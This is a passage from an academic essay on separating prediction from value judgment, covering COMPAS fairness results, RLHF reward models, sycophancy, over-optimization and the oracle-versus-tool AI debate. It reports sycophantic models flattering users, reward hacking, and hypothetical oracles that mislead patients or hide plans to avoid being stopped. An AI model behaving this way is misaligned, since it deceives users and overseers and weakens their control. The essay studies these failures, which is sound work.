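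**Abstention.** Some systems can decline to answer and refer a case to a person, much as Levi's scientist suspends judgment. But referrals cause delay and take staff time. Suppose a missed case counts as a loss of 9, a false alarm as 1 and a referral as 0.5. If p is the probability of disease, clearing a patient has an expected loss of 9p, and flagging her has an expected loss of 1 − p. The system should therefore clear patients whose probability of disease is below about 0.06, flag those above 0.5 and refer everyone in between. If the loss from a referral is 0.9 or more, the system has no reason to refer anyone. So a developer who sets the range in which a system abstains is weighing three losses, rather than the two involved in a simple threshold.

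The label "safe" works like Rudner's drug example. Nothing is free of risk, so "safe" has to mean "low enough risk". Two moderation tools with the same definition of harm could match on every post's probability of causing it and still label thousands of posts differently, because their thresholds differ. Like the surgeon's red screen, this weakens the division-of-labour version of the separation claim, but not the component version, because the developer can change the threshold without retraining the model.

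### COMPAS and the impossibility results

In 2020, the philosopher Justin Biddle applied the argument to software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. He argued that its designers face trade-offs at many points and that their choices reflect their values. The best-known such tool, Northpointe's COMPAS, gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) recounts two of its cases. Brisha Borden, a Black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanours, scored 8. Vernon Prater, a White man whose record included two armed robberies and one attempted armed robbery, scored 3. ProPublica also reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants had been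 scored as medium or high risk.

Northpointe replied that its scores meant much the same for both groups. Both sides had their figures right, and Northpointe's showed that 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants with medium or high scores went on to reoffend.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained in 2017 how this was possible. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives

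FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have different base rates, a tool with the same PPV and the same FNR for both must have different false positive rates, unless it never flags anyone wrongly or never flags a reoffender at all. Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
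| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 233 | 140 |
| False positive rate | 0.47 | 0.20 |

Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 0.20 while keeping its false negative rate at 0.3 would raise its positive predictive value to 0.78. A flag would then be stronger evidence against members of that group than against members of the other. In Broward County, the recorded base rates were about 0.51 for Black defendants and 0.39 for White defendants. COMPAS missed 28% of Black reoffenders and 48% of White reoffenders. With these figures, the formula gives false positive rates of about 0.44 and 0.23, close to those ProPublica reported.

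This might look like a problem only for verdicts, which Jeffrey's scientist would leave to others. But Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for the scores themselves. Suppose a tool gives calibrated probabilities in each group, so that a group's average score equals its base rate, b. Let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of people who don't. Then

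(1 − b) × x + b × y = b, and so x = (1 − y) × b / (1 − b).

If x and y are the same in both groups but b is not, the equation can hold for both only when y is 1 and x is 0, meaning the tool predicts perfectly. With an imperfect tool, either the equation fails for at least one group, or x or y differs between the groups. For example, if the equation holds and reoffenders score 0.6 on average in both groups, non-reoffenders will average 0.4 in a group with a base rate of 0.5, but only 0.17 in a group with a base rate of 0.3.

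The result doesn't make a probability of reoffending a value judgment. Someone who asks how likely a defendant is to reoffend wants a calibrated answer, and adjusting the scores until x and y matched across groups would make the answers false. The content version of the separation claim is therefore compatible with the theorem. But the theorem does rule out the hope that reporting the probabilities well enough, short of perfection, would also spread the burden of error evenly.

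Accuracy doesn't determine how that burden should be spread. Take 100 people who each have a 0.5 probability of reoffending. Moving them from "low risk" to "high risk" replaces about 50 false negatives with about 50 false positives, so the total number of errors stays about the same. Even using that total as the standard assumes that detaining someone needlessly is as bad as releasing someone who reoffends. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson therefore sees the dispute over fairness in these tools as a new version of the argument from inductive risk. People who want equal false positive rates are concerned about defendants who would not have reoffended, while people who want equal predictive value want a score to mean the same for everyone. Better data could reduce the errors in both groups, and might show that part of the gap in base rates comes from policing. But as long as the base rates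 differ and the predictions are imperfect, the two sides can't use data to settle which kind of equality matters more.

Ma and Valton ask whether a score can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it, and they disagree about Borden's case. One thinks the prediction itself wronged her. The other thinks it wouldn't have wronged her if nobody had acted on it or made it known. Even if the first is right, that would be a reason not to make certain predictions about people, but it wouldn't make those predictions value judgments.

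COMPAS scores are ranks, not probabilities. An 8 places a defendant in the eighth decile of a comparison group. Northpointe sorted the ranks into low, medium and high risk, so judges received a label whose cut-off the company had already chosen. To follow Jeffrey's advice, a judge would have needed the probability behind the score and a threshold of her own.

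## Reward models: predicting what people approve of

Chatbot developers usually train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores shape the chatbot's behavior directly, whereas a judge who sees a risk score still decides what to do with it. The claim that prediction can be separated from value judgment is harder to defend here because the reward model predicts value judgments.

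### From a comparison to a standard

Suppose a woman with a cold tells a chatbot that antibiotics will clear it up and asks which one to take. In answer A, the chatbot sympathises and names an antibiotic. In answer B, it tells her that antibiotics don't work on colds because viruses cause colds. Developers show pairs like this to people, called raters, and record which answer each rater picks.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a prediction:

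P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If r(A) is 1.2 and r(B) is 0.4, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 0.69. Training minimises log loss, as it does for most ordinary predictors. The loss is 0.37 if the rater picks A and 1.17 if the rater picks B, in which case training lowers r(A) and raises r(B) slightly. If 69 out of 100 raters pick A, the average loss is smallest when the gap between the scores is 0.8. The predictions depend only on this gap, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

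The developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the ideal result of this training in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(β × r), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the chatbot originally gave only answers A and B, equally often. After training with β = 1, it gives A 69% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred A, but with β = 5 it gives A 98% of the time.

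"Raters will prefer A" is a prediction, and 0.69 is the right probability for it here. "A is better" is a value judgment, which anyone who cares about the woman's health would reject. "Produce A" is an instruction. The Bradley-Terry formula gives only the prediction, which becomes a standard for judging answers when a developer chooses to maximise r. Another developer could use the same reward model to find questions on which raters like bad answers, and then write better ones.

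So the content version of the separation claim still holds, because predicting what raters will choose is different from endorsing their choice. The component version holds only during training, when the reward model is a separate program. The finished chatbot, like a network trained to copy doctors' decisions, has no separate input for values.

### Whose approval counts

A gap of 0.8 between a reward model's scores for two responses reflects how often raters pick one over the other, but not why they pick it or how much the choice matters to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't available to the reward model.

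The raters' instructions are one example. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, half the comparisons come from raters who were told to pick the more helpful and honest answer, and half from raters who were told to pick the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the whole dataset. They tested the models on ordinary requests and on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

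| Raters' instructions | Reward model prefers the harmful answer | Reward model agrees with raters on the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the helpful answer | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Pick the harmless answer | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both sets combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

All three models predict human judgments, and they differ because the developers asked the raters different questions.

The choice of raters also matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' ratings. Suppose 80% of the customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Each of them loses one unit of benefit by reading about it, while each of the other customers gains 20. Mentioning the grant then brings an average gain of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But 80% of raters prefer the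 answer that leaves it out, so that answer's reward is 1.39 higher. If the assistant originally mentioned the grant half the time, training with β = 3 would reduce that to about 1.5% of the time.

LaCroix (2026) would call this a misalignment of principals, the people a system is supposed to serve. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* argues that a system can perform almost perfectly and be open to inspection, yet serve one group to the detriment of another. On this view, developers should ask whose interests a system is aligned with and what others lose as a result.

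When raters disagree, the reward model also has to merge their choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on evenly sampled pairs ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The result can differ from majority rule. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 60% of its comparisons against both Y and Z. Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore ranks Y above X, although most raters prefer X. It predicts that only 42% of raters will pick X over Y, because no single set of scores can reproduce all three results. If the developers had left Z out of the comparisons, X would have ranked first.

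Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the 60% pretended to like Y least, Y's average would fall to 40% and X would win.

Developers can't avoid the problem by collecting more comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that even with unlimited data, no learning method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. Average benefit may also be the wrong goal, because it gives extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences, which they say could be dangerous. Their method gives each answer a range of scores, which keeps the disagreement visible. When they ranked answers by the bottom of that range, one version trained on the combined data ranked the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time instead of 25.1%, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. But this approach lets a minority's strong objection outweigh a majority's approval,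 and developers have to decide whether to allow that.

### Sycophancy

Even raters who agree with one another can approve of the wrong answer. Answer A is an example of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to go along with what users believe or to flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues traced how raters' bias can become a chatbot's habit. Let q be the share of a chatbot's original answers that agree with the user's false belief. Weak training raises that share by about

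β × q(1 − q) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

With q = 0.5, a reward gap of 0.8 and β = 0.1, agreement rises from 50% to 52%. Stronger training raises it further, but agreement falls if answers that correct the user earn more reward.

They then measured the gap in public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of questions, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a chatbot more sycophantic on the first group of questions and less so on the others, so optimization amplifies a bias in either direction.

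*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers doesn't show whether the rater preferred the better answer or the more agreeable one. That is true of a single choice, but a developer can change who rates the answers and what those raters know. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, for instance, that the bias toward agreeable answers is strongest when the person who wrote a question also rates the answers, because they may believe a mistake the question contains.

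The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. Instructions to testers also mattered, since OpenAI had told them to focus on tone and style without mentioning sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because users had rated it well.

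Newer models are still sycophantic. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in conversations where a simulated user pressed for a particular answer over five messages. The models gave in to the user or were otherwise sycophantic in 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of conversations. An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's rate from 27.4% to 3.1%. But in a separate set of conversations, the same instruction made the model more likely to ignore or distort what the user had said about her feelings, which happened in 15.5% of conversations, up from 0.9%. A longer instruction that also asked for proportionate warmth reduced sycophancy to 8.2% without making replies colder.

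Other measurements of the trend conflict. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested was sycophantic, with no significant change since 2024. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found that 17 models reversed their stance on between 5.3% and 55.7% of topics, and that more capable models did so less. It measured capability by scores from LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes on pairs of answers, so the models people preferred there were less sycophantic.

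What people approve of in the moment can differ from what they say they want. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people most often said they wanted in AI. Naveed and Fain then tested four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, each with different instructions. After a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. Yet when 200 people discussed policy questions with the four versions, they rated the accuracy-first version lower for respect than the most sycophantic one (an average of 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47) and trusted it less than the version without special instructions.

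Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked its tone. Their results are still consistent with earlier work. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again.

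*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that even deliberately sycophantic chatbots didn't polarise people's choices, so it is less clear how much harm sycophancy causes. It matters more for the separation claim that a reward model can contribute to sycophancy while predicting its raters correctly. Better prediction won't fix that, so someone has to decide that part of what raters approve of shouldn't count.

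### Over-optimization

Reward models also mispredict what raters will approve of, and training a chatbot to maximize the predicted reward often amplifies these errors. Over-optimization begins when further increases in the predicted reward lower the true reward. Leo Gao and colleagues showed this in 2023, using a large reward model in place of human raters so that they could measure the true score. As training moved a chatbot away from its original behaviour, the true score first rose with the square root of the distance, then levelled off or fell.

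*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reproduces the pattern with only five possible outputs, so everything can be calculated exactly. The reward model overrates two bad outputs that are initially rare. Average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 as the optimizer moves away from other poor outputs, then drops to 0.40 as it increasingly picks the overrated ones.

A reward model can therefore predict choices between ordinary answers well and still be a poor target for training. Its test scores measure its accuracy on answers that developers sampled, but the trained chatbot gives different ones. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the reward model's accuracy among the very best answers determines the result of training.

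*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

More preference data allows more optimization, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

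σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, K is the distance from the original behaviour (measured by KL divergence), M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that suit a given question. If 2pM is 1,000, the data can support a gain of at most 3.7σ, however far training goes. Doubling that limit would take about a billion times as many comparisons. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this form fitted the results closely.

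According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the same decline appears in methods that skip the separate reward model, and collecting fresh feedback slows it, but with diminishing benefit. Still, over-optimization is a prediction error, so developers can reduce it without settling any dispute about values. When raters prefer the agreeable answer, developers can't reduce sycophancy without settling such a dispute.

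### Values and mistakes in behaviour

Behaviour alone doesn't reveal which parts of a person's choices come from her values and which come from her mistakes, so we can't use it alone to model the mistakes and subtract them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which measures how much she wants each result, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

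Suppose a patient always takes the medicine that will cure her. She may be rational and want to be well, or she may be perfectly anti-rational, wanting to be ill and always doing what least serves that want. In general, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), and the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) predict identical behaviour in every situation. The patient might also want nothing and act from fixed habits, or want exactly whatever she does and so never make a mistake. Unlike the ambiguity in Jeffrey's theory, which arises even for a rational agent, this one arises because the observer doesn't know how rational the person is.

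Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Reversing both signs barely lengthens the program, so a preference for simplicity doesn't distinguish R from −R. It also favours the patients who want nothing or never err, because a program describing them needs little more than a record of their behaviour. A realistic account would have to add, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate. These results assume a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is more complex but don't prove it.

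They present the result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The comparison is loose, since what a person wants is a fact about her. But an observer needs a standard of good reasoning to call one of her actions a mistake, and can't get that standard from her behaviour.

People nevertheless judge one another's motives all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The Bradley-Terry formula makes one such assumption, namely that raters usually pick the answer they value more and otherwise err at random. The assumption rules out the anti-rational rater, and it also counts every systematic mistake as a preference. If 69% of raters wrongly believe that antibiotics cure colds, their error raises the score of answer A.

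Owain Evans and colleagues replaced random error with models of particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimated people's preferences at the same time. This can work if the researchers model the right biases. Another approach is to look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. The call looks the same either way, but an observer who could read Alice's reasoning as a program would see whether she had relied on her cards or Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose. For a human brain, the observer would first have to work out which activity represents the cards.

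Few people would object to ruling out the patient who wants to be ill, but the woman with the cold is a harder case. If she prefers answer A, she may value comfort over accuracy, or she may not know that A is wrong. A researcher could make and test an ordinary prediction about whether she would switch to B after reading a medical leaflet. Giving her informed choice more weight than her first one is a value judgment, though a widely shared one. In other cases, people disagree about what counts as a mistake, and a developer who corrects for users' "errors" decides the question for them. This weakens the division-of-labour version of the separation claim.

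### Writing the standard down

Developers can instead write down what makes an answer good. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers using written principles, and its choices replace some human choices. Rubrics are more specific, listing the criteria for a task and the points each is worth. A language model usually does the marking. *Chasing the Tail* reports the use of rubrics in science, health, instruction following and agent training.

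A rubric for the woman's question might give three points for explaining that antibiotics don't work on colds and one point for sympathy. Answer B then beats answer A by three points to one, whatever most raters prefer. Swapping the points would make A win by the same margin. The points are therefore a value judgment, like the cost ratio in a medical decision, and other people can read them and object. Shapira and colleagues see their findings as support for feedback based on explicit rules, because it needn't inherit raters' biases.

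Someone still has to choose the criteria. Pulipaka and colleagues object that an earlier test of sycophancy could penalise a chatbot for acknowledging a user's feelings. They put warmth on a separate scale, so a cold but accurate reply passes one part of their test and fails the other. Applying the criteria also takes judgment. When people used them to mark conversations, their agreement was only about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues for rules about what a system must not do, but a rule against causing harm still needs a definition of harm.

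Rubrics don't prevent over-optimization either. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics improved on a separate health test until about step 240, when it scored 31.2%. Its test score then fell while its rubric score rose to 72%. For the same reason, Pulipaka and colleagues warn developers not to use their own marking system as a reward.

A rubric brings the component version closer to being true. If developers record the result for each criterion separately from the points it earns, a hospital that cares more about sympathy can recompute every answer's reward without hiring new raters. The hospital would still have to retrain the chatbot to change its answers.

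## Oracles and tools that answer but do not act

A chatbot trained on a reward model learns to produce answers that people approve of. An older proposal was to limit very capable machines to supplying information, leaving all the judging and acting to people. An oracle AI affects the world only by answering questions. A tool AI calculates and displays options but does not carry them out. An agent selects and carries out actions in pursuit of goals. A route planner on a phone is a tool and a driverless car is an agent, though both could use the same software to choose a route.

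### What an oracle has to aim at

In their 2012 paper on oracles, *Thinking Inside the Box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom divided an AI into an intelligence module and a utility function, much as the component version of the separation claim does. This division suggests an easy way to build an oracle, by attaching a utility function that rewards only true answers.

But truth alone is too low a standard. A patient learns nothing from "You will recover or you won't", although it is true. A list of the position of every molecule in her body would also be true, but she couldn't read it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom therefore held that an oracle needs "informative accuracy". It has to use human concepts, such as illness and cure, and trade some truth for simplicity. "The drug usually works" is less accurate than a table of survival rates, but many patients would find it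 more useful. How much accuracy to give up depends on what the patient will do with the answer, so even an oracle built only to inform needs some standard of what matters to her.

### Karnofsky's tool

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the Singularity Institute and its allies imagined an oracle as an agent locked in a box, with goals that its makers had to contain or perfect. He made this objection in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), his assessment of the institute, a charity that wanted to make sure the first very powerful AI had goals compatible with human ones.

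Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings. In his description, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool displays A, its likely effects and other actions that would give a high P. Karnofsky argued that programmers who can separate these steps can replace "execute" with "display", and that the resulting program would have no overarching "want" and therefore no reason to deceive anyone about its results.

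He had written out the design in more detail a year earlier, in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the charity. The pseudocode in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) has six parts:

| Part of the program | What it does | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| `construct_utility_function` | Turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes | A guess about the user's values |
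| Loop over `all_possible_actions` | Takes each action on a fixed list in turn | The options |
| `prediction_function` | Works out what an action would lead to, using fixed data | A prediction |
| `utility_function` | Scores that outcome | The user's values, if the guess was right |
| Comparison with the best score so far | Keeps the action if it scores higher | Arithmetic |
| `report` | Shows the winning action and its consequences | A choice of what to show |

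The program as written satisfies the component version of the separation claim, because a user can replace the utility function without changing the prediction function. Karnofsky thought only the prediction function needed to do more than existing people and computers could.

This part worried Tallinn, who feared that such a machine, given an extremely hard mathematical question, might take over more resources to answer it. Karnofsky replied that the function was a calculation on fixed data, and that people also work out what an action would do without performing it. His 2012 essay adds that a tool that needs more data could recommend collecting it and leave the decision to its users. Karnofsky's answer is a good one for the program as written, because nothing in the program acquires computers or data.

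### Plans nobody has checked

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that most of the difficulty lies in several lines of the program, where it is easy to miss.

The simplest planner loops through every possible plan. If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need over 3,000 years. Real planners therefore take shortcuts. Some route-finding methods guarantee only that a route is within a certain factor of the best one, and the details of the method determine which of the acceptable routes the user gets. Yudkowsky also pointed to the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can calculate exactly what a sequence of turns will do, yet researchers needed decades to write a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. So a planner's answer depends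 partly on the user's goal and partly on which plans the algorithm can easily generate.

A planner's shortcuts can affect whose values it serves well, even though a shortcut isn't a value judgment. Suppose a planner easily finds drug treatments but rarely generates changes in diet. Its forecasts for the drugs may all be correct, and the patient may be free to refuse every one, but she never gets to consider the diet she would have preferred. The choice of comparison class for an omnipredictor has a similar effect.

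Users also can't check many of the answers they get. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn, the full reason for the move may be a tree of billions of positions. If an oracle proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can tell by reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A computer can check a proof, and a laboratory can make the protein and test it. But nobody can test a forecast of a policy's effects over 50 years before deciding whether to adopt it.

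Where people can't check an answer, they depend on `report`, the step that describes the consequences to the user. Yudkowsky thought this step became alarming once someone tried to specify it, however harmless it sounds. The program might model the user, predict what she would believe after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. It would then be searching for ways to affect a person, and its designers would have to decide which effects it should select for.

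### The cheapest cure

Yudkowsky illustrated this with an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks how to get rid of his disease as cheaply as possible. The machine answers that he can't and will certainly die soon. He despairs and takes his own life. The disease is gone, he has spent nothing on treatment, and the forecast of his death was correct.

Changing the standard for a good answer doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a treatment cures three-quarters of the patients who complete it, and nobody recovers without it. If patients hear an honest forecast, 80% of them complete the treatment, so 60% recover. If they hear that the cure is certain, they all complete it, and if they hear that treatment is useless or unnecessary, none of them start. Here are four possible messages, with invented figures for how pleased patients are when they hear them:

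| Message | Expected squared error (lower is better) | Patients who recover | Pleasure on hearing it, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your chance of recovery is 60%." | 0.24 | 60% | 5 |
| "You will die whatever you do." | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| "The treatment will cure you." | 0.25 | 75% | 8 |
| "You will recover without treatment." | 1 | 0% | 10 |

Whether a machine is scored on accuracy, recoveries or patient satisfaction, an honest message to patients would not get the highest score. Accuracy would favor telling patients they will die. Recoveries would favor promising a cure, which is false for a quarter of them, and satisfaction would favor telling them to skip the treatment that might save them.

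Squared error doesn't reward honesty here because the forecast affects the outcome. Designers of counterfactual oracles try to avoid this problem by scoring them only on forecasts that nobody reads. We could instead require that events happen as often as the machine forecasts. This rules out the last two messages but not the first two. Choosing between those requires judging whether it is better for patients to recover or to die. Almost everyone would agree on the answer, but it is still a value judgment, and it can't be derived from the accuracy of the forecasts.

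### Separating the answer from its presentation

Defenders of tools answered that nobody had proposed such a machine. In the discussion thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, one commenter objected to the cheap cure example: if the patient's death counts as getting rid of the disease, then the machine was wrong to say he couldn't get rid of it. That is a fair objection to the original wording, but the table doesn't depend on it. The better objection was that a tool chooses its answer separately from how it presents that answer, so it wouldn't pick words to make a forecast come true unless someone specifically programmed it to.

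The disagreement is about which of two quantities the program maximises. For an action a, a message m and a utility function U, they are

E[U | people carry out a]

E[U | people read m].

Karnofsky's pseudocode ranks actions by what would happen if people took them, then displays the highest-ranked one. The cheap cure requires ranking messages by what people would do after reading them.

Karnofsky suggested a concrete version in the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. The program would compute a plan, and a fixed routine that no utility function controls would print it. A second fixed routine would answer questions about the plan's effects. People would examine the plan, adjust the program until its plans looked safe, and carry them out by other means. They would automate more of the process only after the program had repeatedly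 produced good plans.

Yudkowsky answered that AIXI has nothing readable to print, because it predicts its own sensory inputs by combining an enormous number of programs that needn't represent the world in terms people would recognise. More generally, he argued that someone who asks about a plan's effects wants to know about the effects they care about. For example, a plan might free a large amount of computer storage by deleting everyone's music. If the machine has no information that people value music, its report may omit the deletion, and if it lists every change to every file, the report will be too long for anyone to read in full.

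Karnofsky replied that ordinary software already solves this problem. Nobody could follow the raw calculations behind Google Maps, yet its map makes the result clear. He was right about route planning, where designers know in advance that drivers care about time, distance and tolls. Choosing what a fixed display shows is still a value judgment, but people make it openly, and users can ask for a different display. Designing a fixed display is much harder for a machine that answers questions about anything. Its designers must either leave out consequences they failed to foresee or let the machine estimate which ones matter to the user.

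In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) concluded that the standard for a good summary plays the role of an agent's utility function and is about as hard to get right. He also showed why ranking plans instead of messages doesn't fully remove the incentive to mislead. People can abandon a plan halfway. If the prediction function accounts for this, a plan whose harmful purpose becomes obvious after the first step will score worse than one that achieves the same result less noticeably, because people will stop the obvious one. So a program can rank misleading plans highly without selecting messages to mislead, as long as its utility function rewards the result.

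Even so, the defenders were right that the two designs differ. A search over messages can favor misleading users about any plan, while a search over plans favors it only when a concealed plan works better. Yudkowsky didn't entirely deny that tools might be safer. But besides predictions and utilities, Karnofsky's program needs a rule for what to display, and for open-ended questions that rule requires information about the user's values.

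### Why tools might become agents

Tallinn raised a different problem in 2011. Anyone with a powerful oracle could add a simple "master" program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and then carries out the answer. His example was a program that asks which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a program was probably easy to write, but he expected people to be careful. He wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless someone connects the two, and that connecting them was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person.

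Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that letting a tool AI act on its own answers is very tempting. People who ask for directions, for example, want to reach a destination and would rather not drive at all. Human approval also takes time. If a person needs an hour to review what a machine produces in an hour, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the pair's speed. The person may also stop contributing anything useful. In chess tournaments where people and computers played as teams, the human players at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern reports, teams increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

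Gwern's second argument is that agents will also predict better, because choosing what to compute, what to learn from and what to observe is a decision problem. Suppose people have a disease exactly when a marker in their blood is above some unknown level, and a laboratory has 1,000 blood samples ordered by marker level. A learner that chooses which sample to test next for the disease can halve the remaining range each time, so it finds the cut-off in about ten tests. Testing samples at random would usually take hundreds. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

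This last step compares ideal systems. Gwern acknowledges that a real agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless, and the argument doesn't cover whether the agent is safe. Gwern also defines "action" so broadly that it includes a network choosing to focus on one part of an X-ray. That choice affects nothing outside the computer, so the network can still be an oracle. Ordering another blood test does affect a patient, but Karnofsky's tool could recommend the test and leave a doctor to order it, though this would take longer.

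The argument also bears on values, though Gwern doesn't discuss this. A machine that chooses its own observations needs some measure of which errors matter, even if it only makes predictions. The best next test is obvious in the cut-off example, but when diseases are uncertain and the budget is limited, it depends on which decisions the forecasts will inform. A learner serving patients with a treatment threshold of 0.1 should test people whose risk might be just above or below 0.1. A patient with a threshold of 0.5 will then get less reliable forecasts near 0.5, where she needs them most.

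In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong described another way a tool could become an agent. He argued that when the people who control an AI ask it for the best plan, the answer will often involve using the AI itself, because it is an unusually powerful resource. The AI can recommend this without any desire for power, simply because the plan scores well.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI could become as capable as people need through a large collection of services, each with a bounded task and limited resources. One service might search for drug molecules, another might predict which are toxic, and a third might design the trial. No single system would need long-term goals of its own. Services may act as well as answer, so Drexler's safeguard is the limit on each task. People would still have to choose each service's goal and decide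 how the services fit together.

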